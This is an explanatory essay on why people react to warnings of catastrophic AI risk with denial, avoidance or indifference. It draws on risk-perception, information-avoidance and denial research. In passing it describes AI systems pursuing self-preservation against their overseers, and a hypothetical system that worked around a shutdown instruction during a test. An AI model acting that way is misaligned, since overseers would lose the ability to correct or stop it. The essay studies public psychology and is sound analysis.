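# Discomfort about the risks of advanced AI and how it affects people's willingness to engage

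## What people are reacting to, and what counts as a reaction

In 2023, warnings that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe, even human extinction, spread from specialist circles to mainstream news. Many people who hear these warnings find them unpleasant. Some change the subject, some doubt the claim, some answer that more immediate problems deserve the effort, and a few start to campaign. Psychologists, pollsters and campaigners disagree about why people react in these ways. This matters because a campaigner who thinks fear drives listeners away will write a different leaflet from one who thinks listeners found the argument weak.

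### The warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the Turing Award laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The statement doesn't explain how extinction would happen. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio describes two routes. Someone might deliberately instruct a very capable system to do something terrible, or someone might set up an autonomous system that pursues its own goals, such as keeping itself running, against the wishes of the people around it. Researchers call the second outcome loss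 of control, meaning that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or impossible. Experts differ widely on how likely this is. Some call it implausible and others think it likely enough to take seriously, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by the security association ASIS International.

Surveys tend to conflate existential risk from AI with present harms, so a person who tells a pollster "I'm worried about AI" may be thinking of losing their job or of human extinction. Existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. It is narrower than catastrophic risk, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines as something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of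 the social and political order. Present harms are the damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as lost jobs, bias, misinformation and harm to children. The International AI Safety Report covers both. Its three categories, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* sets out, are malicious use, malfunctions (which include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability) and systemic effects such as those on the labour market.

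### Dread

Some dangers frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest, and others far less. In the 1970s a group of American psychologists, including Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, set out to measure what makes the difference. In their 1978 study, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes, they gave respondents a list of 30 activities and technologies and had them rate every one on nine characteristics:

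- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether the harm comes at once or later
- how well the exposed people understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far people can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people have learned to live with it or feel dread at the thought of it
- how likely the consequences are to be fatal

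Researchers in this tradition also collect ratings of how risky each hazard is overall, how acceptable it is, and how strictly governments should regulate it. They then run a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together and replaces each group with a single underlying dimension. If hazards rated as uncontrollable are nearly always rated as fatal too, the two ratings probably carry much the same information.

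Two groups of features came up repeatedly, and Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in the journal *Science*, became the standard reference for them. "Dread" describes hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and forced on people, often with the benefits going to somebody else. "Unknown" describes hazards that are new, invisible, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed. A third factor, the number of people exposed, also appeared repeatedly but is used less. Lay people's judgements of risk follow these factors closely, while experts rely more on estimated fatalities. *High impact low probability events* rejects the common view that the public is irrational, because lay people consider things that a fatality estimate leaves out, such as controllability and threats to future generations.

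On paper, an AI catastrophe seems to fit the far corner of this map almost perfectly. Loss of control is uncontrollable by definition, extinction is fatal to everyone, and hardly anyone outside a few companies has had a say in whether to run the risk. An AI catastrophe also counts as "unknown" because nobody has ever observed such an event, it lies in the future, and specialists disagree about it. The scores record how people perceive a hazard, not whether it is real, so an imaginary hazard could score just as high.

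Actual ratings of AI are harder to interpret than that prediction. The closest match is *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), in which 300 Italian workers rated seven digital hazards, from phishing to generative AI, on nine seven-point scales adapted from Slovic's tradition. Generative AI was the only hazard in the quadrant for high dread and high unknown. Yet when asked simply how risky each hazard was, the same workers put it near the bottom, together with browsing the internet and well below stolen passwords. The questionnaire's description probably explains a good part of this, because it defined generative AI as software that produces images, texts and videos, with ChatGPT as an example. The workers did not rate a machine that escapes human control, so the results don't show whether a takeover scenario would score even higher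 on both dread and unknown.

There is less evidence about the catastrophic scenario itself. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* reports on a comparison of public and expert opinion in which citizens were deeply concerned about a total loss of human control, while experts thought it highly unlikely. Perceived risk also lowered the public's overall opinion of an application much more than it lowered the experts'. This fits an older finding, which *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) traces across several technologies, that people tend to see useful technologies as safe and risky ones as useless, as if they judged both usefulness and risk from a single overall feeling.

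The two-factor map may not be reliable in every case. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports that when researchers applied the nine measures to COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, the answers did not always group into dread and unknown. And if AI bothered people mainly because it was unfamiliar, a year of using it should have calmed them somewhat. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' views of AI science and scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became a more common part of daily life. One year is a short test, and opinions of scientists are only a rough proxy for fear of the technology, but the result offers little support for the idea that the unease will wear off by itself.

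### Belief, worry, attention and action

People who dread a hazard can still differ in what they expect to happen and what they do next. Public arguments about AI often confuse these feelings, expectations, and actions, so believing that the risk is real, feeling worried about it, paying attention to it, and acting on it need separate terms. The engagement that matters for public debate is what people do with the topic, from reading and talking about it to forming a view and taking action.

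Even belief has parts. Bengio invites his readers to put a probability on each of four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people intend.
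- D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose two people both put A at 80% and B and C at 50% each. One thinks the defences have a 50% chance of holding, which makes the overall risk 30%. The other puts that chance at 95%, which makes the risk 3%. They agree about where the technology is going, but a survey that asked only about the final outcome would classify one as a believer and the other as a sceptic.

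Worrying about AI is also different from judging it to be dangerous. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which presents a questionnaire measuring how threatening people find AI, treats perceiving a threat as necessary for fear but not sufficient, because a person can judge something dangerous without feeling much. People can also worry about AI without paying it much attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points out that around 60% of people in various polls say loss of control concerns them, but AI ranks low when people list important problems, and searches for "AI extinction" have stayed extremely low. The paper emphasizes the ranking because politicians respond to the problems that voters put near the top. Search counts are a less reliable measure of attention, because a person who settled on a view long ago has no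 need to look anything up.

In the Italian survey, which covered everyday computer security and not AI catastrophe, workers who worried more did not always take more precautions. Carbone and Marcatto's team sorted the workers into four groups by how much dread and uncertainty the seven hazards aroused. One group, which they called Concerned Bystanders, had medium-to-high scores on both and reported the fewest precautions, such as checking where a link leads before clicking on it. The group with the least dread reported more precautions than the Bystanders, by about 0.7 standard deviations, and so did the group with the most dread, by about 0.4. Knowledge seems to explain part of this pattern, since workers who rated their own expertise higher also reported more precautions. However, the groups overlap a good deal (an index of separation with a maximum of 1 averaged only 0.10) and every measure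 is a self-report, so the labels are best treated as rough descriptions.

An invented example makes the four easier to tell apart. Helen teaches chemistry at a secondary school. In March she reads an interview with an AI researcher, finds it convincing, and puts the chance of disaster at perhaps one in ten, but she sleeps well. In June she watches a film about a machine takeover and lies awake for two nights, although her estimate has not changed. By September her mother is ill and Helen has not read about AI in weeks, but the thought still makes her stomach turn when it comes up. In November she signs a colleague's petition for stricter AI laws, mainly because chatbots are writing her pupils' homework. In a poll on likelihood, Helen would count as a believer. In a ranking of national problems taken in September, she would count as indifferent. The petition's organisers would count her as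 a supporter, though her main reason for signing had nothing to do with extinction.

### Denial

Commentators would readily say that Helen in September is in denial. The sociologist Stanley Cohen did more than most to give the word a usable meaning. In *States of Denial* (2001), he examined how people who know about atrocities carry on as before, and he sorted denial by what a person rejects.

*Literal denial* means rejecting the fact. For AI, it would mean asserting that no computer program could ever escape human control and that the researchers who say otherwise made it up.

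In *interpretive denial*, a person accepts a fact but gives it a different meaning. For example, someone told that an AI system had worked around an instruction to shut down during a test might agree that it happened but call it an ordinary software bug, with no bearing on whether AI can be controlled.

In *implicatory denial*, people accept both the fact and its usual meaning but reject what would seem to follow. An example is "Yes, it might kill us all, but that's for governments to sort out." Cohen includes in this category all the phrases people use to excuse themselves from feeling disturbed or acting.

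In everyday speech "denial" is an accusation, but Cohen allows that a denial can be correct. Governments and individuals sometimes deny events that did not happen. Implicatory denials can be sound too. He grants that a newspaper reader can do nothing about death squads in Colombia and that stepping into a mugging may be stupid. A chemistry teacher who says she has no influence over AI companies may also be right.

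He also points to what he calls the denial paradox. To call someone's "I didn't know" denial, the speaker has to assume that the person did know. After a massacre, documents and witnesses can support that assumption. An AI catastrophe has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it will, so anyone who calls a sceptic's doubt "denial" has assumed the point in dispute. This problem is most serious for literal and interpretive denial. Implicatory denial is easier to apply to AI, because the person already accepts the danger and only their lack of response needs explaining. Even then, an observer would have to rule out other explanations, such as powerlessness or a more urgent worry like a mother in hospital.

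People on all sides of the AI debate offer psychological explanations for each other's reactions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, lists six speakers who hold that complacency and denial delay safety work. Two others trace the fear of AI to fiction and culture, and one attributes it to the status anxiety of men who dislike the prospect of a smarter machine. Another complains that talk of a superintelligent uprising hides present harms. Each of these is a claim about what other people are thinking and needs its own evidence. Denial is therefore a hypothesis about a particular reaction, and it should be tested against more ordinary explanations such as disbelief, distraction and lack of time.

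There are three competing explanations for these reactions. The first is that people look away because the thought is frightening or awkward to raise in company, and some avoid information they could easily get. The second is that a danger with no precedent, no date and no link to people's own lives arouses too little feeling to hold their attention, even if they sincerely believe in it. The third is that doubters are sincere, that scepticism is a reasonable response to a disputed forecast, and that fear makes the danger look bigger than the evidence warrants.

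## The view that people look away because the thought is frightening or awkward

Campaigners and AI researchers who believe the danger is real often hold this view, usually after seeing other people shrug it off. They think many listeners understand the warning but are put off by how it would feel to take it seriously, or by how they would look if they said so to others. Psychologists and economists have studied similar reactions in medicine, investing and politics for decades. Some of that research holds up well, but one theory that campaigners have relied on holds up poorly.

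### What campaigners describe

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in TIME magazine, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) imagines that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. One would expect a rush to deflect it. He cites a recent survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI similar odds, but writes that the most influential responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation". His title refers to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which a workable plan to save the planet loses out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and political convenience.

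Tegmark then restates common replies to AI warnings as replies about the asteroid. "There is no asteroid" stands for the claim that machines can never match human intelligence, and "It won't hit us for a long time" for the claim that such machines are decades away. Two of the replies are about looking away. He thinks most people who take human-level AI seriously are "so scared and/or excited about it" that they discuss only lesser risks and leave out superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Under "Don't talk about the asteroid", he attributes the silence to reluctance, which he considers logical for companies that fear regulation and researchers who fear for their funding.

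The analogy assumes what sceptics dispute. Anyone who repeats the measurement of an asteroid's path gets the same answer, but nobody can measure AI's path that way. Most of the replies on Tegmark's list are also arguments, and he answers them with arguments, which suggests he does not see them only as symptoms of fear. He also allows for "more innocent explanations" than self-interest, such as the difficulty of fearing something nobody has experienced. That difficulty implies that people feel too little fear, whereas looking away implies that they feel too much.

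*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a web page by PauseAI, describes the feelings involved more fully. PauseAI is a campaign group that wants to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. It says the warning clashes with the comfortable beliefs that people can easily control technology, that someone clever is in charge, and that "I will probably grow old, and so will my children". Listeners therefore look for another reason why scientists would say such things, such as wanting money or attention, or having joined a cult. "It can be easier to dismiss the messenger than to internalize the message," the group writes. Under the heading "We don't like to think about our death", it adds denial and compartmentalization (keeping a thought sealed off from the rest of one's life). It also cites Bengio's admission that he hadn't wanted to think too much about the danger of his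 own work. People who do take the danger seriously may feel as if they had received a cancer diagnosis they can do nothing about.

Two of PauseAI's remarks on the same page count against this account. PauseAI says that people tend to react first with ridicule and disbelief, and that fear often comes only after they have thought about the subject for a long time. It also says that a superintelligent AI doesn't trigger the instinctive fears people have of heights or large animals. If fear comes later, it can hardly explain the initial ridicule. A defender could answer that people sense a thought will be unpleasant before they feel its full force, much as someone may leave a letter from the hospital unopened. Economists have worked out when that kind of avoidance makes sense.

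### Why someone might prefer not to know

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) collects a large body of evidence that people refuse information even when it is free. Investors, for example, log in to their retirement accounts less often when the market has fallen. In one experiment, researchers offered participants test results for two herpes viruses. To avoid learning the result, 5% of participants gave up a $10 payment for the first virus and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. These findings conflict with standard economic theory, in which information is valuable only because it leads to better decisions, and useless information can be ignored. Under that theory, people should refuse free information only for strategic reasons, as when a negotiator is better off not knowing how little their own side would accept.

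Refusing to look is the simplest way to avoid information, but people can also receive it and then ignore it, find fault with it or forget it. In experiments from 1967, participants listened to speeches through static, which they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to clear the static from a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than from one affirming it, and nonsmokers did the opposite. Someone who hears all the warnings about AI could still avoid their content in one of these ways.

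The economists' explanation is that people care about their beliefs directly, as well as about what those beliefs help them do. Let *p* be the probability that a person gives to disaster and *D*(*p*) the distress that this belief causes. Let *V* be the value of the information for the person's decisions, in the same units as distress. The person looks if

*V* > average *D* after looking − *D* now.

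Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20%, and an evening of reading would change that. There is a 3 in 4 chance that the reading would lower the estimate to 10% and a 1 in 4 chance that it would raise it to 50%. The two outcomes average out at 20%, as they should, because a person who expected the reading to push the estimate up overall ought to have raised it already. The effect on peace of mind depends on how distress grows with probability:

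| Distress | Now, at 20% | If the estimate falls to 10% | If it rises to 50% | Average after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100*p*² | 4 | 1 | 25 | 7 |
| 10√*p* | 4.47 | 3.16 | 7.07 | 4.14 |

In the first row, distress rises faster and faster as disaster becomes more likely. Good news would lower the person's distress by 3 units and bad news would raise it by 21. Looking raises distress by 3 units on average, so this person reads only if the information's value for some decision exceeds 3 units. In the second row, the first suspicion causes most of the distress, and further bad news adds less and less. Looking now lowers distress by about a third of a unit on average, so the same person, with the same beliefs about AI, would read even if the information were useless.

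Both patterns seem possible for extinction. One parent may find even a 1% chance of losing their children unbearable and be barely more troubled by 50% than by 20%, while another stays calm until disaster looks likely. So knowing that a person is afraid isn't enough to predict whether they will look away. Fear can also lead people to seek information, and Golman and colleagues concede that theories built on the first pattern predict far more avoidance than researchers observe. In one experiment, participants even paid to learn a fact that could not have changed their best choice. The reviewers suggest that people often seek information out of curiosity.

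The model also shows why avoidance is most likely when nothing can be done. Suppose the person in the first row could take a step worth 16 units if the news were bad. The news is bad one time in four, so the information is worth 4 units, which is more than the 3 units of distress it causes, and the person reads. If the best available step were worth only 8 units, the information would be worth 2 and the person would not read. If no step would help, the value of the information, *V*, is zero and nothing offsets the distress.

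Medical studies fit this prediction well. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, 33% to 47% of people wanted to be tested for a disease when it had no treatment, and 80% to 93% wanted the test when a treatment existed. In a survey, 39% of respondents said they would rather not know their chance of getting cancer, and those who thought little could be done to prevent cancer were more likely to feel this way. Many people who know they are at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, never take the test, and they make much the same life decisions as people who have tested negative.

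Most people have very little influence over AI companies, so for them *V* is small. PauseAI ends its page by telling readers that they can write letters, go to protests or donate money, which in the model is an attempt to raise *V*. But a small *V* also explains why someone who isn't afraid would skip the reading. It takes an evening, and a person who feels nothing about AI and expects to learn nothing useful has no reason to spend one on it. Counting how many people have read about the subject therefore can't distinguish those who avoid it out of fear from those who see no use in it.

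### Reminders of death

In the Huntington's and herpes studies the bad news concerned the person's own body. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction provoke a special kind of resistance because they remind people that they will die. They expect a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch the public's attention and then meet with active dismissal, and they suspect that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". They base this on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. Its argument runs as follows:

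1. Humans, unlike other animals, know that they will die, and this knowledge is a source of dread.
2. Cultures offer protection. A religion, a nation or a set of shared values gives people a purpose beyond mere survival, and people gain self-esteem by living up to it.
3. A reminder of death threatens this protection. At first people push the thought out of their minds.
4. After a short delay the thought is still near the surface, and people cling more tightly to their culture's values. They think better of those who praise the culture and worse of those who criticize it.

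Researchers use the term "mortality salience" for the state of having been reminded of one's own death. *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual experiment. Some participants write about the details of their own death, and others write about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone reads an essay for or against their country and rates the essay and its author. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

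Hundreds of studies reported such effects, many of them with few participants. Many Labs 4, a replication project, repeated a well-known 1994 study in which Americans who imagined their own death expressed more pro-American views than those who imagined watching television. Twenty-one laboratories collected data from more than 2,000 people. Some laboratories followed a procedure that experts in the theory had approved, and others designed their own. The main analysis covered 1,550 people at 17 of the laboratories. The psychologist Daniël Lakens (2022) reports a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, and concludes that any effect is too small to matter. Treger and colleagues also report a series of failed replications.

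Defenders of the theory replied that the project had not followed its own plan. Tom Pyszczynski, who had helped run the original experiment, argued in 2020 with Armand Chatard and Gilad Hirschberger that the plan required at least 40 participants in each condition at each laboratory. When they included only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

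Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, tested both positions on the same data. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the results. The defenders' exclusion rules left between 225 and 699 people, depending on whether the analysis kept everyone or only white, American-born participants who identified strongly with their country. The estimated effects were somewhat larger, from 0.08 to 0.18, but the rules had discarded so much data that the Bayes factors were close to 1 and favoured neither side. Hoogeveen's team then ran the analysis under all 45 distinct combinations of exclusion rules that anyone had proposed. In 43 of them, the data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The other two favoured an effect by odds of only about 1.5 and 1.7 to 1, and each used less than half of the participants.

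The failure doesn't prove that the effect never occurs. In an account published by the Center for Open Science, the project's team allows that reminders of death might matter only in certain political climates or after a catastrophe such as a terrorist attack. But the team says that confidence in the field now requires a convincing new demonstration. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of between 643 and 825 studies, concludes that some of them reflect real effects, but that many individual findings may be spurious. It recommends that future replications follow expert guidance strictly and assume a correlation of 0.18. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, more than twice the upper limit of the interval Many Labs 4 found.

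Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested an earlier step in the process by having 3,447 students at 22 laboratories write about either their own death or dental pain. Some then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, but only about one extra word for every six people. Students who did the task immediately also produced more of these words than students who first read an article about a hotel. Many terror management researchers had expected the opposite, because in their theory people suppress the thought of death at first and it returns later. Much of the testing took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when students in both groups may already have been thinking about death, so the effect could be larger in calmer times.

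Even if the theory were well established, it would not by itself predict how people respond to warnings about AI. It predicts that people reminded of death will defend their values, and whether that makes them reject a warning depends on what those values are. The reminder should make a believer in technological progress more hostile to the warning, but it might make someone who already distrusts large technology companies more receptive.

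Trippenbach and colleagues also mention two cases that don't fit their argument well. In a footnote, they acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety, including themselves, to act, and suggest that such people are unusually able to bear the thought. A simpler possibility is that those people found the warnings convincing. The second case is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that shifted public opinion, although it reminded viewers of death at least as forcefully as any leaflet about AI. Trippenbach's team attributes its success to Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, which had made the danger familiar to its audience. That may well be right, but it would mean that familiarity decided how viewers responded and that the reminder of death did not stop them from engaging. Unfamiliarity, rather than fear of death, could also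 explain why extinction was the weakest theme in the team's own message test.

The research on medical tests and investments supports the look-away view better than terror management theory does. People sometimes avoid bad news about themselves, and explaining this does not require a theory about culture and mortality.

### Complicated problems and unwelcome solutions

People may also avoid a subject because it makes them feel ignorant. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, propose a chain of reactions to problems that seem too complicated to understand. People first come to feel dependent on the government to handle the problem. Depending on a government they think incompetent would be uncomfortable, so they start to trust it more. They then avoid learning about the problem, because what they learn might reduce that trust. This keeps them ignorant, and the cycle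 continues.

In the first of five studies, 48 Canadian undergraduates read about two obscure experimental energy sources, plasma toroid fusion and electrodynamic fusion. Half read plain descriptions and half read descriptions full of jargon. On a nine-point scale of how well they understood the technologies, the students who read jargon averaged 3.28, against 5.24 for the others. All of them then rated how far they trusted Canada's energy agencies to manage each source. Shepherd and Kay predicted that the students who read jargon would trust the agencies more, even if the technologies seemed harder to manage, and they report that the evidence supported this. The later studies also measured dependence and the wish to avoid information, and extended the research to the environment and the economy. People avoided information when it was negative or when they couldn't tell in advance whether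 it would be.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was only 48 students, and small samples were part of the trouble with terror management research. The idea does fit AI in one respect, since explanations of how a system might escape human control quickly become technical. PauseAI similarly complains about its own side, saying that reading posts on the forum LessWrong "can feel like reading a foreign language". But the explanation depends on trust in government, so it does little to explain why someone who finds AI baffling and has no faith in politicians to deal with it still doesn't read about it.

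A person can also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, ran four studies of this, three on the environment and one on crime. In one experiment, participants all read the same scientific statement about how far temperatures would rise this century, along with one of two policies to limit the warming. Among Republicans, 22% agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy relied on government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market.

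The crime study found the same pattern on the other side of politics. Participants who favoured gun control read about the frequency of home break-ins and were more inclined to believe the figures when the proposed remedy was stricter gun laws than when it was looser ones. Troy Campbell said in a Duke University release (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

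This is motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, and it does not require a fear of death. The remedies that campaigners propose for existential risk from AI include long pauses in development and strict controls on companies. An engineer who loves the work, or an investor who dislikes regulation, has a reason to hope that the danger is not real. Tegmark quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. But people who wanted to rein in technology companies long before they heard about extinction risk also have a reason to find the warnings persuasive, so neither side can cite solution aversion as evidence that only its opponents are biased. Researchers can test for solution aversion without settling whether the danger is real, by keeping the warning the same,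 changing the proposed remedy and measuring whether belief in the danger changes.

### Silence in company

The explanations so far concern individuals. The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied a whole community that knew about a danger but hardly mentioned it. She spent the winter of 2000–2001 in a rural Norwegian community she calls Bygdaby. The snow came unusually late that year, the ski slopes relied on artificial snow, and the ice on the lake was too thin for fishing. In *Living in Denial* (2011), she reports that residents noticed the weather and linked it to climate change, but that the subject rarely came up in local politics and people soon dropped it when it came up in conversation.

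In interviews, people told Norgaard that thinking about climate change made them feel helpless and afraid for the future. Some also felt guilty because Norway had grown rich on oil. Local rules also shaped which feelings people could properly show. Adults were supposed to stay calm and in control, and teachers felt they owed their pupils some optimism. Talking at length about climate change broke these rules, so people changed the subject or joked, and others let them. Norgaard calls this socially organised denial, because people kept it up together through ordinary good manners. In Cohen's terms, it is implicatory denial.

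Norgaard's interviewees told her that they believed in climate change and were troubled by it, whereas observers of the AI debate mostly have to assume such belief and concern. But her evidence comes from a single community, and she arrived convinced that its silence needed explaining. A resident might have said that nobody in a small Norwegian town could do much about the world's climate and that there were more useful things to discuss.

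People who worry about AI have also feared seeming odd. PauseAI recalls that people laughed the first time someone raised extinction at a White House press briefing, and it suggests that such reactions discourage others from asking. It quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune: "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried." Politicians also risk embarrassing themselves with a public mistake, because the subject is technical. Critics have called people cultists for warning of extinction, or accused them of advertising for the industry.

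This kind of silence can sustain itself. Suppose that Helen, the chemistry teacher from the earlier example, eats lunch with five colleagues, and all six have privately wondered whether AI might end badly. None of them has heard the others mention it, so each concludes that the rest would find the idea silly. They talk about the timetable instead, just as they might if none of them were worried. None of them is in denial, and if one spoke up, the others might be relieved.

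If embarrassment was the main obstacle, it should have weakened once respected people spoke openly. Tegmark complained in April 2023 that mainstream media shied away from the subject. A month later, the Center for AI Safety's statement showed that eminent people shared the worry, yet public searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searching is private, so embarrassment is a poor explanation for that result, though it better explains why people who are already worried don't bring the subject up at work or at dinner.

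### Telling avoidance from indifference

Cohen's denial paradox applies to this view, because anyone who says that people are looking away has to show that they were aware of something to look away from. Golman and colleagues call avoidance active only if the person knows that the information exists and either has free access to it or would decline it even if it were free. Most people who have never read about existential risk from AI probably don't meet both conditions. Some don't know there is anything to read, and others would read it if they had time.

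A researcher could meet both conditions by using the design of the herpes experiment. The researcher would offer one group a few dollars to read two pages on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, offer another group the same sum to read two pages on an equally technical but harmless subject, and count how many people in each group refuse. If more people refused the pages on AI, that would show some aversion to the topic, though they might be tired of hearing about AI or distrust whoever wrote the pages.

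If fear is why people refuse to read about the risks of AI, their refusals should follow the pattern that fear produces elsewhere. They should be more common among people who already suspect the worst, just as women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or fading. They should be rarer when readers are promised good news or told about something they can do that would really help. If awkwardness is the reason, people should be willing to read alone what they decline to read in front of colleagues, and should admit to worries in an anonymous survey that they don't mention to friends. If the proposed remedy puts people off, their estimate of the danger should change when the remedy does. Someone who has read the arguments, thinks they are weak and will happily discuss them over dinner shows none of these signs, so calling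 that person frightened is only a guess.

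## The view that the danger is too remote and abstract to be felt

A rival explanation is that people may ignore warnings about AI because the warnings arouse too little feeling, rather than because they are avoiding fear. People hear that AI could end humanity, perhaps agree, and feel about as much as when they hear that the sun will burn out one day. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), noticed that people who would feel horror if a doctor told them their child had cancer "will discuss the extinction of humanity with perfect calm". He suspected that catastrophes far larger than any in written history put people into a different frame of mind, in which they treat the end of the world like something from a myth or novel. He called this an anecdotal observation, and regretted that there were no experiments yet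 on the psychology of existential risk. Most of the case for this view therefore comes from general research on how people judge and feel danger.

### Knowing about a danger and feeling it

Helen, the chemistry teacher, lost two nights' sleep over a film that left her estimate of the danger unchanged. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) explain how this can happen in *Risk as Feelings*. People's judgement of a risk depends mostly on its probability and severity, while their feelings about it depend much more on how vividly they can picture the outcome, how soon it will come and whether they have lived through anything similar. When the two differ, people often act on their feelings.

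In one experiment that the review describes, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an unpleasant outcome at different odds. To avoid losing $20, people offered $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a brief but painful electric shock, they offered $7 at 1% and only $10 at 99%. They seem to have reacted to the thought of the shock, which is much the same at any odds.

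People would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, so a small chance can weigh heavily if the outcome is easy to picture. This counts against the idea that AI warnings fail because the odds sound low. The theory predicts that a warning will leave people unmoved if it brings no picture to mind, even if they think disaster is fairly likely.

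Fear also grows as a danger approaches. When a researcher told groups of volunteers to expect a strong shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes, average heart rates were lowest in the group with 12 minutes to wait. In another study, students could earn $1 by telling a joke in front of their class a week later. Nine agreed, but six backed out when the time came, while none of the 49 who had refused changed their minds.

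Evolution may also play a part. People easily learn to fear snakes, spiders and heights, but often feel little fear of cars or cigarettes, even when they know the danger. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that global warming might have the same problem, because the public may not be frightened enough to accept sacrifices until long after policymakers conclude they are needed. PauseAI makes the same point about AI when it says that superintelligence triggers no instinctive fear. But the experiments involved shocks a few minutes away and jokes a week away, so applying their results to a catastrophe that may be decades off, or may never come, is a guess, though a natural one.

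### Psychological distance

Psychologists call how far an event feels from a person's own here and now its "psychological distance." *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) distinguishes four kinds: distance in time, in space, between oneself and other people, and between the real and the hypothetical. According to the theory, people think about distant things more abstractly. A year before a friend's wedding, for example, a guest might think about love and celebration, while the day before they might think about what to wear and how to get there.

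An AI catastrophe is distant in only some of these ways. It lies in the future and may never happen, but extinction would reach every place and every person. If people feel that it would happen to somebody else, the feeling comes from how they picture it.

The theory itself has done badly in its largest test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each person took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and chose between two descriptions of everyday actions, one giving the action's purpose and the other its physical steps. Locking a door, for instance, can be described as securing a house or as turning a key. The theory predicts that greater distance will make people choose purposes more often.

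The original 1998 experiment found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations for distance in time, and the new one found 0.08. The difference for distance in space shrank from 0.55 to 0.04. Making an event less likely had an effect of 0.03. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the wrong direction, but this disappeared once the team allowed for how pleasant the answers sounded.

So distance barely changes how abstractly people think, at least on this questionnaire, which is the most widely used measure in the field. The experiments didn't measure fear, and a distant danger could still arouse less of it for some other reason. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a paper on hikers affected by wildfires, reports little evidence that making climate change feel closer is enough on its own to spur people to act, though climate campaigners have often hoped it would be. Many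 of the findings that support the idea are correlations. People who feel that climate change is close may also do more about it, but both could come from caring about the environment.

### Examples that come to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. To demonstrate it, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most people said that more begin with R, because words like "rope" come to mind more easily than words like "park", but more words have R as their third letter.

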